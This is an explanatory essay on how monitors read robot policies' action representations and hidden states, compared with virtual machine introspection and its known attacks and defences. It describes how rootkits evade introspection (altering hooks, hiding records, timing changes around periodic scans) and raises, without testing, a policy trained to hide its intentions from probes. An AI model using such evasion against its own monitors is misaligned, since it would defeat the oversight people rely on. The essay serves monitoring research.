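# The Semantic Gap Between Learned Action Representations and the Monitors That Judge Them

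## What a monitor sees when a learned policy acts

The semantic gap is the difference between the low-level data a monitor can see and the high-level meaning its rules refer to. Security researchers described it in the early 2000s for virtual machines, where a program outside the machine reads bytes of memory but has to apply rules about files and running programs. The same gap arises with learned policies, which are trained models that map observations and instructions to actions. A learned policy acts through numbers, whether it drives a robot or operates a computer. A monitor is any person or program that reads a policy's outputs or internal states to judge them, and it has to work out what the numbers mean before it can apply a rule such as "keep the knife away from people".

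*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest robot policy. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid running the policy picked car parts with 96% success, though the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials. General-purpose language models can also drive robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, wrote and ran code that completed 61 of 100 episodes of household and light industrial work with a simulated humanoid.

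### From camera image to motor

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command. The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which produces robot actions from images and a written instruction. A large network, already trained on ordinary images and text, processes the instruction and a camera picture of the table. Each layer turns its input into a new vector of numbers, called the hidden state, and passes it on.

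Policies differ in how they turn these hidden states into commands. In π0.5, one of the VLAs that Grant and colleagues examined, a smaller network (the "action expert") uses them to fill 50 positions with the coming action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that the policy outputs at once. Other policies first produce a code or a string of tokens, which a decoder translates into commands. Either way, the result is a handful of numbers per time step. A single arm commonly takes seven, six to move and turn the hand and one to work the gripper. A controller converts them into motor currents that move the arm. Often nothing checks the numbers on the way. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the deployment script of OpenVLA, an open-source model, sends raw outputs to the motors without testing whether they are within bounds.

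A monitor can tap this chain at any point, and what it gets depends on where.

| Stage | What the monitor can read | What it still lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden state | A long vector of numbers at each layer and position | Any key to what the numbers stand for |
| Latent code | A short vector, or the number of an entry in a learned table | The decoder, and often the scene as well |
| Token | A whole number from a fixed vocabulary | The tokenizer and its scale |
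| Decoded command | Targets for the hand or the joints, a chunk at a time | The whereabouts of the soup, the basket and any people |
| Movement | Joint sensors and camera images | The instruction, and the chance to prevent what has already happened |

Reading gets easier down the table and intervening gets harder, but much is still missing even near the bottom. When Grant and colleagues moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. They attribute this to the policy replaying a path tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace. To test this, they copied hidden states from one task into a run of another, and π0.5 followed the copied task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The effect was weaker in two other VLAs, at 52% for SmolVLA and 57% for GR00T N1.5. If they are right about the soup, the commands in the successful and failed runs were probably much alike,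 and a monitor that decoded every command perfectly would still have needed to know where the basket was.

### The forms an action can take

An action representation is the form in which a policy encodes the actions it will take, and it determines how much processing a monitor must do before it can interpret them.

The simplest scheme gives every number its own token. *FAST* (Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version, which RT-2 and OpenVLA made standard. It divides the range that each dimension covers in the training data into 256 equal bins and outputs the bin number. Suppose the hand's sideways movement per step ranged from 2 centimetres left to 2 centimetres right. A move of half a centimetre to the right then falls into bin 160. To convert that token back to centimetres, the monitor needs the range and the number of bins, but even for this simple scheme, papers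 differ on the number of bins. *TokenPB* (2026) gives 512 for the same two models, which would make token 160 a move of three quarters of a centimetre to the left.

A monitor that knows the right scale can read binned tokens about as easily as any action representation, since each token covers one dimension at one moment. They are much less suited to training. Two arms with 14 dimensions between them, controlled 50 times a second, produce 700 tokens for every second of motion, and the values hardly change from one step to the next. A network can therefore score well by repeating what came before. Pertsch and colleagues showed this with a toy problem in which a small model had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they raised the number of time steps from 25 to 800 while keeping the curves the same, the error rose until the model just copied its first value. On real robots, policies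 with binned tokens made no progress at clearing a table at 20 commands a second or folding shirts at 50.

FAST, the remedy they published in January 2025, compresses a whole chunk before turning it into tokens. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Rescale each dimension so that the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data land on −1 and 1.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, the operation behind JPEG images, which rewrites each dimension's curve over the chunk as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry the overall shape, fast ones the sharp jumps.
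3. Multiply the strength of each wave by ten and round to a whole number. Most of the values become zero.
4. Put the numbers in a row, with the slowest waves of all the dimensions first, and pack the row with byte-pair encoding, a method from language models that merges frequent combinations into single symbols. The vocabulary has 1,024 of them.

One second of shirt folding takes 53 tokens instead of 700. For DROID, a large collection of recordings of single robot arms, the count falls from 105 to 29.

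Every step can be reversed, apart from a small loss in the rounding, so a monitor with the tokenizer can recover the commands. But it now has to decode the whole chunk to learn any part of it, such as what the gripper does halfway through, because one token may hold parts of the motion of several joints and each wave runs the chunk's full length.

FAST fixes the waves in advance and learns only the packing. With a learned codebook, the building blocks are learned too. One network compresses a chunk into a vector, which is replaced by the nearest entry in a learned table, and another network rebuilds the movement from that entry's number. *FASTer* (2025) uses residual vector quantization, in which each additional code corrects the error left by the previous ones. Reports differ on how good these codebooks are. Pertsch and colleagues found them adequate for coarse movements but poor at fine,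 fast ones, while *FASTer* reports a better balance of accuracy and code length than earlier tokenizers. The main problem for a monitor is that entry 161 of a learned table may have nothing to do with entry 160, whereas bin 161 means nearly the same movement as bin 160. *ActionPiece* (2026) adds a training signal to preserve the physical order of actions in their codes, which suggests that this order does not arise automatically.

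Many policies use no action tokens. Diffusion and flow-matching policies start from random noise in the shape of an action chunk and refine it step by step into a usable one. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) notes that, unlike in token-based policies, the chunk takes shape directly in action space. Other policies, such as OpenVLA-OFT, predict the continuous values outright. In both cases, the monitor only has to undo the scaling of the values, but it has no token vocabulary on which to base rules. If it reads a chunk before refinement ends, the chunk is still partly noise. Faster generation does leave the monitor more time for a check. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, needs about 100 milliseconds and ten refinement steps to generate a one-second chunk, while the same model with FAST tokens needs roughly 750 milliseconds.

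Latent actions are the action representation furthest from motor commands. Each one is a learned code for the change between two observations. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to learn these codes. An encoder infers a short code from two consecutive video frames, and a decoder predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code is much smaller than a frame, so the encoder cannot copy a whole frame into it, and the hope is that the code captures the action instead.

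Developers use inferred action codes because video is abundant, whereas recordings with motor commands attached are expensive. They can label any amount of video with these codes, train a policy to predict them, and then use a small set of labelled recordings to map the codes to a real robot's controls. But nothing in the video identifies which changes the agent caused, so a code may also carry exogenous change, meaning change in what the camera observes that the agent's action did not cause, such as a person walking through the background. A monitor that interprets such a code as the robot's action may therefore mistake the person's movement for the robot's.

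A monitor can read the program when a language model acts by writing code, as the ones Artificial Analysis tested do. That seems to make these models easier to monitor, but the monitor still has to determine what the program does to the robot or computer when it runs.

### The gap in its original setting

The term "semantic gap" comes from virtual machine monitoring, a problem with more tractable parts. A hypervisor is the software layer that runs virtual machines, and a guest is the operating system inside one. *SoK*, a survey from about 2014 by Jain, Baig and colleagues, says the semantic gap was identified twelve years earlier. It explains that monitoring a guest from outside is useful because malicious software that gets into an operating system can switch off the security software there. The hypervisor is mostly out of the malicious software's reach and is a smaller target, with half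 a million lines of code in Xen, one such hypervisor, against twelve million in the Linux kernel. Interpreting a virtual machine's memory and processor state from outside is called virtual machine introspection (VMI). The drawback is that the security rules refer to files and running programs, while the hypervisor has access to memory pages and processor registers.

Suppose a monitor has to list the programs running in a Linux guest. Linux keeps a record for each one, with its owner, its priority and dozens of other fields. The monitor gets the layout of that record from the kernel's source code and finds the list's known starting point in memory. It uses the layout to read the fields of the first record, follows the pointer to the next, and repeats this until the list ends.

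This works as long as the layout matches the exact kernel version and the compiler that built it, and the guest is not partway through changing the list when the monitor reads it. It also requires the guest to keep every running program on the list. A compromised guest may leave out the program the monitor is looking for, so the list can be incomplete even if the monitor makes every inference correctly. Jain and colleagues therefore separate the engineering problem (the weak semantic gap) from the security problem (the strong semantic gap).

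The robot case is fairly similar. The policy corresponds to the guest, and its hidden states, codes and tokens correspond to the guest's memory. "This program belongs to the administrator" becomes something like "the arm is about to let go of the soup over the floor". For tokens and codebook entries, the tokenizer or decoder, together with its scale, corresponds to the record layout in the source code, and a monitor can in principle obtain it.

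Hidden states have no such counterpart. Programmers designed the Linux record and wrote down its fields, but training produced the layout of a hidden state, so a monitor has to learn that layout from examples. Some VMI tools also learn from examples, by observing a trusted copy of the operating system and inferring the patterns its records follow, but their results can be checked against source code.

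The comparison also fails because the contents of memory determine whether a program is running, but not whether setting down a can is the right thing to do. As Gupta notes, that depends on the action, the observation and the instruction taken together.

### Probes and AUROC

Much of the evidence on robot policies and language models comes from probes, which are small models trained to predict a chosen property from hidden states or latent codes. For example, a researcher could run the soup policy a thousand times, half with the instruction to fetch the soup and half with the instruction to fetch the milk, and save a hidden state from each run. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "soup" if the sum is above zero. Training on 800 of the runs sets the weights. If the probe then gets 190 of the other 200 right, the instruction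 can be read from the hidden state.

A probe could correctly read the instruction from a policy's internal representations even when the policy relies almost entirely on its camera input. Grant and colleagues found that probes could easily recover the instruction from inside the VLAs they studied. Yet on one set of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 99.2% of the time with the instruction and 96.0% of the time with an empty one, presumably because the scene was enough to identify the goal.

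Researchers mostly compare monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success. Suppose a monitor gives two failed runs scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two successful runs scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The failure scores higher in three of the four possible failure-success pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor would have an AUROC of 1.

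In Gupta's simulations, which used 50 to 100 episodes per policy, monitors varied widely in how well they predicted failure. The rate at which commands reverse direction predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.93 for VQ-BeT, a policy with a learned codebook. Counting breaches of a speed limit, which Gupta calls the most common safety mechanism in VLA deployment code, gave 0.52 for ACT, a policy that outputs continuous chunks, and 0.41 for a diffusion policy. The diffusion result is worse than guessing because successful runs involved larger movements, so runs with more breaches were slightly more likely to succeed. AUROC measures only ranking, so whoever deploys the monitor still has to choose a threshold, and where failures are rare, even a monitor with an AUROC of 0.93 can raise more false alarms than true ones.

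### Four views of the gap

Published work takes four broad positions on the semantic gap. The most optimistic is that the gap is an engineering problem and better tools can close it. The second is that every reading depends on trusting the monitored system, so the tools fail exactly when that system is hiding something. The third is that the monitor and the machine must interpret an action the same way, or the monitor approves one movement and the motors carry out another. The fourth is that the monitor should judge an action by its effects instead of reading its code.

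Experiments can partly settle which of these is right. Better tools will help with action codes only if a code keeps its meaning from one scene or robot to the next. Reading hidden states is useful only if they reliably predict failure, and having a model describe those states in words adds something only if the descriptions are true. Judging actions by their effects requires none of this, but it may be difficult because the same movement can be a success or a failure depending on what someone asked for and where the objects were.

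## The view that better tools can close the gap

The case for treating the semantic gap as an engineering problem rests on how quickly the tools improved. In the early 2000s, a monitor could list the programs in a guest virtual machine only if an expert had first worked out how that operating system arranged its memory. *Space Traveling across VM* (Fu and Lin, 2012) presented a method that it described as bridging the gap automatically. A user starts a clean copy of the same operating system on a second machine and runs the ordinary command for listing programs, which returns the guest's list instead of the second machine's own. Recent work on robot policies reports similar early results, with small probes that recover positions, movements and tasks from numbers nobody designed to be read.

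### Describing the guest's records

An introspection tool needs a description of the records it is looking for and a way to find them in memory. Jain and colleagues cite a count of 29,488 records of 231 types in one running Linux kernel, and that count covers only the core set for scheduling, memory management, and input and output. Many fields in these records point to other records.

Experts wrote the first descriptions by hand. They noted where each field sits and added rules to weed out false matches, for example that a certain pointer is never empty. This automates only the search. Experts also have to repeat the work for each new Linux kernel, and one comes out every two or three months. Dolan-Gavitt, Leek and colleagues (2011), whose tool *Virtuoso* replaced much of this work, mention in their talk notes a security company that spent 60 hours reverse engineering the new networking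 code in Windows Vista.

Source code already contains the descriptions, so the next tools extracted them from there. The main difficulty was generic pointers, which don't declare what type of record they lead to. *Mapping Kernel Objects to Enable Systematic Integrity Checking* (Carbone, Cui and colleagues, 2009) analysed the kernel's code to work out every type that each such pointer could lead to, and used pattern matching to settle the ambiguous cases. The resulting tool correctly identified 99% of the data that a Windows Vista kernel had created while running. The paper estimates that earlier tools may have reached only 28%.

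Tools of this kind fail on pointers that no longer lead to valid data. Linux, for instance, keeps some directory entries on a list of items waiting to be freed, and their pointers may lead to memory that the kernel has since reused. The kernel never follows those pointers, but the record's definition does not rule out following them. A monitor that follows one misreads what it finds, and then misreads everything that the supposed record points to. *Tracking Rootkit Footprints with a Practical Memory Analysis System* (Cui, Peinado and colleagues, 2012) describes a search that corrects such errors and stops them from spreading. On 848 memory dumps from real Windows crashes, the search typically took 30 to 160 seconds per dump and had near-perfect accuracy. It found rootkits, malicious programs that hide inside the kernel, in 95 of the dumps.

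Others relied less on following pointers. *LiveDM* (Rhee and Xu, 2010) used the hypervisor to record each block of memory as the kernel allocated it, along with the place in the code that requested it, and later looked up the type in the source. This needs a kernel built with debugging information, so Rhee and Xu had to recompile two of the three Linux kernels they tested. *SigGraph*, by Lin, Rhee and colleagues, identified records by the pattern of pointers between them and scanned all of memory for that pattern. A poster by Lin (2011) compares this method with descriptions based on field values. For one type of network record, the value-based description missed 27.9% of the instances and the pointer pattern missed none. For one file-system record, the false-positive rate was 97.6% with the value-based description and 0.5% with the pointer pattern.

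Other tools learn their descriptions from a clean running copy of the system. Dolan-Gavitt, Srivastava and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Signatures for Kernel Data Structures*, profiled a kernel to see which fields it used most, then overwrote those fields with unusual values to see which changes stopped it from working correctly. The description is built from the fields the kernel needs. Jain and colleagues explain that such a description should match every location the kernel could use as that type of record, but will also produce some false matches. With this method, an expert doesn't have to choose the fields, but it requires a clean copy to experiment on and fails if the monitored system behaves differently from that copy.

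Speed is a weakness of all these methods. Searching kernel memory takes from tens of milliseconds to several minutes. *MACE*, a tool from 2014, found over 95% of the records in 100 Windows memory images, with a precision above 96%, but needed a few minutes per image. Most monitors therefore search only at intervals, so they detect a problem after it has happened and miss anything that appears and disappears between searches.

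### Reusing the guest's own code

An operating system already contains code that finds and interprets its own records, and it runs that code whenever a user asks for a list of programs. Virtuoso copies this code. A programmer writes a small program that requests the list on a clean machine and marks where the answer will be stored. Virtuoso runs this program and records every operation the processor performs, about 6.1 million for one list on Linux. It then works backwards from the answer and keeps only the operations that contributed to it, about 1.1 million. Finally, it translates these into a program that runs outside the guest and reads its data from the guest's memory.

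One recording captures only one path through the code, and a program may follow a different path for an empty list than for a full one. Virtuoso therefore merges several recordings, along with the conditions that determine which path the program follows. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues generated 17 tools this way for Windows, Linux and Haiku, an obscure operating system whose internals none of the researchers knew. Sixteen worked, but the one for reading Haiku's clock failed because Haiku calculates the time from a processor counter, which a memory image does not contain.

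Their reliability test showed that what the clean copy is doing when it is recorded can matter more than the number of recordings. They made 24 recordings of the Windows program lister, five minutes apart, while someone browsed the web and played Minesweeper. They then built tools from random sets of one to twelve recordings and tested each tool on the memory images from the remaining recordings. Reliability rose roughly in line with the number of recordings. But a tool built from only the first recording, made just after start-up, worked on all 24 images of a fresh test set. This was because Windows generates a program's name only the first time it is requested, so later recordings lacked the code for that step.

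The generated tools' running times ranged from 0.2 milliseconds for identifying the current program on Windows to 20.7 seconds for finding a program's file name on Linux. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues considered the tools too slow for live monitoring, though they had written everything in Python and had not optimised it. Virtuoso also cannot follow a task that several programs share, and it may read the wrong part of memory if the guest has loaded part of its kernel at a different address.

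Fu and Lin's tool, VMST, needs no recordings. A program consists of code and data, and the code is usually the same on every machine, so VMST runs the complete, unmodified code on a trusted machine and swaps the data. When the trusted kernel is about to read something relevant to the question, VMST fetches it from the guest's memory instead. If the kernel writes to that data, VMST changes a private copy and leaves the guest untouched.

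The hard part is choosing which reads to redirect. The kernel constantly stops to handle timers, keyboards and other programs, and it would crash if it received the guest's data for any of these or for its own call stack, which records the function to return to. VMST tracks these interruptions and redirects only the reads that serve the monitor's request and do not derive from the call stack.

Fu and Lin tested 15 standard utilities. Seven produced exactly the same text as they had inside the guest, and the other eight differed slightly for harmless reasons, such as the time elapsed since the snapshot. VMST also worked on 20 Linux kernels released between 2002 and 2011, though six of them needed the same 53 lines of extra code.

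VMST slowed ordinary utilities by a factor of 9.3 on average, and the one that lists open files by about 30. For two small modules running inside the kernel, the factor reached 500, because VMST intercepts every instruction they execute. Fu and Lin call 500 an overestimate because the modules normally finish almost instantly, and one of them still finished in 0.06 seconds under VMST. The more serious limits are that VMST cannot read files on the guest's disk, that supporting another family of operating systems would take new engineering, and that it always requires a trusted copy of the guest's own system.

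By this point, supporting a new Linux version took little more than installing it, whereas a single component had earlier taken 60 hours of expert work. This is the strongest argument that better tools can close the weak semantic gap.

### Probing a robot policy

Hidden states can be given only the learned kind of description, and the simplest is a linear probe. In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) tested how much linear probes can recover from four VLAs. They ran π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 on the DROID recordings and on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and ran OpenVLA on BridgeData V2, another collection of real recordings.

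They averaged the hidden states at each layer over all positions to get a single vector, then trained a separate probe for each layer and each quantity. They held back 10% of the data for testing and reported the best layer. The robot's state quantities were the hand's position, its orientation and whether the gripper was open. The action quantities were the commanded changes in each of these, averaged over the chunk for policies that output chunks. In models that generate action tokens, the probes used the hidden states from before the first token appeared. In π0 and π0.5, they used the hidden states of the large network that processes images and text, and left out the action expert.

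Buurmeijer and colleagues scored the continuous quantities by R², the share of the variation that a probe predicts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Scores ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 for position and from 0.53 to 0.99 for orientation. Some of the models receive the robot's sensor readings as input, so the probes may partly be recovering those readings. OpenVLA is a better test because it receives one image and no sensor readings, and its position score was still at least 0.81.

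In every model, the probes predicted actions, which a monitor needs most, much less accurately than states. The action scores also fell by about a third from simulated to real recordings, while the state scores hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on scripted simulations learn a fairly rigid link from state to action, and that human operators' commands are noisier. The simulated results therefore overstate how well a monitor would predict actions on real robots.

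It is also unclear how much depends on the model's design. In their abstract for the machine learning conference ICML, Buurmeijer and colleagues write that action-related features are poorly separable in OpenVLA but accurately recoverable in π0.5. In the paper's current version, they find usable information in all four models, and a larger difference between simulated and real data than between designs.

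To check whether the policy relies on what the probes found, they also changed the hidden states and watched what the robot did. The further they pushed a state along the direction a probe had found for vertical movement, the more the commanded movement changed, as expected if the policy uses that direction. They then built a controller that makes the smallest change needed to bring the probe's reading into a chosen range. On a real arm, π0.5 picked up a mug of coffee by the handle in 14% of 50 runs on its own, in 46% with a better-worded instruction and in 74% with the controller. When the robot had to choose something to put in a blender, the share of runs in which it took a banana instead of a metal fork rose from 52% to 100%. The method needs far fewer resources than VMI. The controller added about 1% to the computing time, and 50 runs of the unmodified policy were enough to train the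 probes.

In the mug experiment, the robot put a finger in the coffee in 26% of runs, even though the controller guarantees that the probe's reading ends up in the chosen range. A monitor relying on that reading would have predicted a handle grasp every time. The intervention may have made the probe less accurate, so the error rate for an undisturbed policy could be lower. Clipping the decoded commands also performed well for simple height limits, which suggests that hidden states are most useful for properties that are hard to express as a limit on the commands, such as the type of grasp.

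### Training codes to be readable

Developers can also try to make the codes easier to read. Latent actions learned only by predicting the next video frame tend to encode more than the action, and *CARE* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training to counter this. Its model takes an image and an instruction and produces a latent action, which is a continuous vector. During training, two decoders use that vector. One predicts the visual features of the next frame. The other receives the coordinates of 256 evenly spaced points in the current frame and predicts where they will be in the next one. A separate tracking model supplies the correct positions, so the first stage of training needs no motor commands. The training data were about 140,000 robot recordings and 100,000 clips of people doing everyday activities.

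To find out how much meaning the codes carried, Shi and colleagues trained a small predictor to name the task in LIBERO Goal, a suite of ten tasks with 50 demonstrations each, and varied the predictor's input. Two earlier methods are LAPA, which picks its codes from a learned table, and CoMo, which uses continuous codes.

| Input to the predictor | Tasks named correctly |
| --- | --- |
| First frame | 31.0% |
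| First frame, repeated ten times | 32.6% |
| First frame and nine LAPA codes | 64.1% |
| First frame and nine CoMo codes | 71.2% |
| First frame and the nine frames after it | 80.4% |
| First frame and nine CARE codes | 84.2% |

Repeating the first frame barely helps, so the improvement comes from the content of the codes, not the longer input. The training method appears to strongly affect how readable a code is, since LAPA and CARE differ by 20 percentage points.

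It is odd, however, that nine CARE codes did better than nine real frames. A summary of a video cannot contain more about the task than the video itself, though it can present the information in a more convenient form. A simpler possible explanation is that CARE's model takes the instruction as input when it produces the codes, so they may partly repeat the name of the task. Shi and colleagues report no test with the instruction removed. If the codes do repeat the task name, they would give a monitor information about what the robot was asked to do, which is already in the instruction, and less about what the arm was doing.

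A second test is less open to this objection because it uses the real motor commands, which change from moment to moment while the instruction stays the same. Shi and colleagues trained another small network to predict these commands from the codes. CARE's codes gave a lower error than LAPA's in all four LIBERO suites, by 48% in LIBERO Goal, and a lower error than CoMo's in three of the four. Shi and colleagues give no error for a predictor that ignores the codes, so the test compares the three methods without showing how good any of them is.

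### What the tools take for granted

Every tool here needs a reference that shows the correct reading. For VMI, this is the source code, an expert's knowledge or a clean copy of the operating system. Learned policies are easier in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the deployed network and run it as often as needed, and the robot's sensors and command logs provide the correct answers for position and movement.

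No such log exists for most of the rules people care about. Someone has to decide which grasps count as safe and label both safe and unsafe examples, and Buurmeijer and colleagues list the need for labelled data as the first limitation of their method. Labels for harmful actions will be the scarcest, because developers try to prevent those actions. Further training may also shift the hidden states enough that the probes need retraining, much as a new kernel release broke the hand-written tools. With 50 labelled runs per probe, retraining would be inconvenient but manageable.

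The tools also assume that the system they monitor has not been altered or trained to mislead them. Reusing clean code partly removes this assumption. Virtuoso's program lister ran its own copy of the guest's code, so it still showed a program that a rootkit had hidden by altering the code inside the guest. But it still relied on data from the guest's memory, as does every other tool of this kind. The robot experiments relied on the assumption even more, since none tested a policy trained to keep its hidden states or codes from revealing what it would do.

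## The view that every reading depends on trusting the system watched

Jain and colleagues complain that researchers had blurred the weak and strong semantic gaps. They consider the weak gap largely solved, but the strong gap, the problem of reading a system that may mislead its monitor, still open. Administrators monitor a guest virtual machine from outside because they don't trust its operating system, yet every tool in the survey assumes that the operating system is benign, at least while the tool is learning to read it.

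Even the engineering isn't quite finished. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) still lists shifting memory addresses and slower guest applications among the obstacles for developers. Better tools can reduce problems like these, but they help much less against an attacker who knows what the tools assume.

### Where the trust comes in

A tool that learns from source code or a clean copy, or reuses a clean kernel as VMST does, needs the guest's kernel to keep working the same way. Some developers took the simpler route of inserting a small reporting program into the guest and having the hypervisor protect it from tampering. The guest's kernel still controls when that program runs and supplies the information it reports.

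Jain and colleagues set a demanding standard for closing the strong gap. A solution could not assume that the guest was benign during learning, or rely on conclusions from the guest's source code without checking them while the guest runs. By this standard, even a new copy from the vendor is suspect, because the vendor might have included a backdoor that a tool trained on that copy would learn to treat as normal.

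Existing tools can be useful without meeting this standard. Jain, Baig and colleagues note in *Introspections on the Semantic Gap*, a shorter 2015 version of the survey, that operating systems can be benign in practice. A typical victim is healthy until an attacker compromises it, so a tool that learned from the healthy system has a fair chance of noticing the change. Every additional check also makes a rootkit harder to write.

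### Attacks and the defences against them

Jain and colleagues sort attacks on VMI by whether the attacker changes the kernel's hooks, its working data, or the meaning of its records. Hooks are stored addresses that determine which function the kernel runs for a request such as opening a file.

| What the attacker changes | Assumption this breaks | Known defence | What the defence still trusts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
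| Code and hooks | The kernel runs the same code as when the tool learned to read it | Write protection, and a list of approved kernel modules | A clean system at the start, and an administrator who can recognise a bad module |
| Data | The kernel's records are complete and consistent with each other | Searching memory for broken invariants | Source code or a training copy that shows only desirable behaviour; a full list of the invariants that matter; changes that last until a scan and show up in a single one; an attacker who cannot outrun the scan |
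| Meaning of data structures | Each field means what it meant during learning | Blocking the changes to code that such an attack depends on | An operating system that is benign and behaves the same during learning and monitoring |

Write protection is the most dependable of these defences. The hypervisor marks each page of memory as either writable or executable, never both, so nobody can overwrite the kernel's code while it runs. This works well for code, which rarely needs to change. Many hooks are harder to protect because they share a page with ordinary data, such as a file's size and modification time. An early system that protected those pages slowed the guest badly because the kernel constantly has to write to them. A later system moved the hooks to a read-only area and altered the kernel to look for them there. But it found the hooks by watching the kernel run, so it could miss any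 that the kernel didn't use during that period.

An invariant is a statement that holds for every healthy kernel. For example, if one record in a two-way list points forward to another, the second must point back to the first. Nobody can be sure they have found every important invariant, though. Linux has several hundred types of record, and many papers concentrate on a few troublesome ones. Some useful rules also can't be checked in a single snapshot of memory. One such rule is that every outgoing network packet belongs to an open connection. This rule concerns a sequence of operations, and the packet's record may no longer show where the packet came from.

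The robust signatures from the previous section rely only on fields the kernel needs to function, so an attacker who changes one to hide a record will probably crash the kernel, and the attack along with it. But if an attacker can change the kernel's code, the compromised kernel may no longer need the same fields.

A cross-check compares two sources that should agree. Linux records running programs in a list for display and again in a tree for scheduling, so a program that appears in only one of them is suspicious. The tool Lycosid compared a program's record with the processor register that locates the memory of whichever program is running. The register is good evidence because the processor itself depends on it. Jain and colleagues liken such contradictions to the "proof of misbehavior" used in distributed computing, where conflicting messages signed by one machine prove that it is faulty.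 A monitor can raise an alarm without determining which source is right, but the cross-check detects nothing if an attacker controls both and keeps them consistent.

These defences also depend on one another. Checking data against invariants is of little use if an attacker can replace the code that the invariants came from, so the monitor also needs write protection. Write protection usually needs an administrator who can tell good modules from bad ones. Adding layers makes an attack harder, but every design in the survey still depends on some trust in the guest.

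### Evidence that the guest must supply

Another option is to require the guest's kernel to prove to the hypervisor that its updates to an application's state are valid. *Rethinking operating system trust* describes InkTag, a system that uses this technique, which is called paraverification.

Suppose a trusted application asks the kernel to make a file available in its memory and reports the request to the hypervisor. When the kernel changes the page tables, which determine what the application finds at each address, it has to state which request the change serves. The hypervisor then checks that the change affects the right region, that the processor's registers hold sensible values for returning to the application, and that the contents match stored hashes of the file, which are short fingerprints calculated from its data. The kernel can refuse to cooperate, but a false justification fails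 the check. The hypervisor can therefore tell what a change in memory was for without guessing or trusting the kernel.

InkTag works because the application is trusted and reports what it requested. An administrator looking for malicious software usually has no trusted program inside the guest to do this, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that InkTag solves a different problem. They still see promise in forcing an untrusted operating system to help inspect itself. As a precedent, they cite virtualization, where developers went to great lengths to run unmodified operating systems until most operating systems adopted small changes that made the job much easier.

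### Scans and inline checks

OSck is a tool that scans memory at intervals. Hofmann, Dunn and colleagues, in *Ensuring Operating System Kernel Integrity with OSck*, describe it as verifying safety properties for large parts of the kernel's working data. Jain and colleagues report that one scan took 50 milliseconds and that running it every 5 seconds kept the overhead at 1%.

That leaves 4.95 of every 5 seconds unobserved. A harmful change that lasts one second has about a one in five chance of overlapping a scan. A permanent change goes unnoticed for two and a half seconds on average, long enough for a program to copy a password file. Scanning ten times as often would raise the overhead to about 10%. Even back-to-back scans would only find changes that the guest had already made, so scanning can detect a violation but not prevent it.

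To prevent a violation, the monitor has to step in before the change takes effect. With write protection, the processor stops the guest when it tries to write to a protected page and hands control to the hypervisor. Every preventive system in the survey relies on some form of memory protection. This is practical for pages that rarely change, but intercepting every write to memory would slow the system too much. It also wouldn't be enough for invariants that span several writes. For example, when the kernel adds a record to a doubly linked list, it sets one pointer and then the other, and the invariant is false in between. A monitor that checks after the first write will raise a false alarm.

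Scans can also catch the kernel halfway through an update. A monitor can ignore violations that disappear by the next scan, but this gives an attacker more time. Alternatively, it can wait to read memory until no processor is executing kernel code, but this means interrupting the guest. Experimental hardware offered a compromise by watching the memory bus and triggering a check whenever something wrote to a sensitive region. In 2014 this hardware existed only in simulators and on reprogrammable chips.

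An attacker who can predict a scan might also make the system look healthy in time for it. Scans disturb the timing of memory access, so software inside the guest may be able to detect them. In the 2015 version, Jain and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited this successfully, but they thought the risk deserved more study.

### Machines that the hypervisor cannot read

Nearly all of this work trusted the hypervisor, and cloud customers increasingly don't want to. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the cloud company, including its hypervisor, can't read it. Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential VMs Explained*, date AMD's version, SEV-SNP, to 2021 and Intel's TDX to 2023. An intruder who gets in through a vulnerable network service can still read the memory, because the processor decrypts it for software running inside the machine. Encryption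 therefore prevents a monitor in the hypervisor from reading the memory it needs to detect that intruder.

Jain and colleagues listed the case where neither the guest nor the hypervisor can be trusted as one that needed finer hardware support. AMD's processors now provide some of that support. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that they divide an encrypted guest into four privilege levels. Each page of memory has separate permissions for each level, and the processor checks them on every access. A level can grant permissions only to lower levels, and only permissions it has itself.

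*00SEVen* (Schwarz and Rossow, 2024) uses these levels to restore introspection. It puts a small monitoring program at the highest level and moves the operating system to the level below, where it can't read or alter the monitor. The owner connects to the monitor over an encrypted channel, and the processor certifies that the owner has reached the right program in the right machine. In ten standard checks, such as listing programs and open files, remote introspection took 69 to 204 milliseconds, on average 20% longer than ordinary introspection of an unencrypted machine.

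Their system can also check inline. They set traps on writes to a few critical tables, and the traps triggered when test rootkits tried to change those tables, so the owner could pause the machine before the infection was complete. Each trap took 13 microseconds with ordinary introspection and about 760 with theirs, even when the owner's analysis program ran on the same physical server. Over a network, it took between one and several dozen milliseconds. Inline checks are now possible on encrypted machines, but reserving them for rare events is even more important than before.

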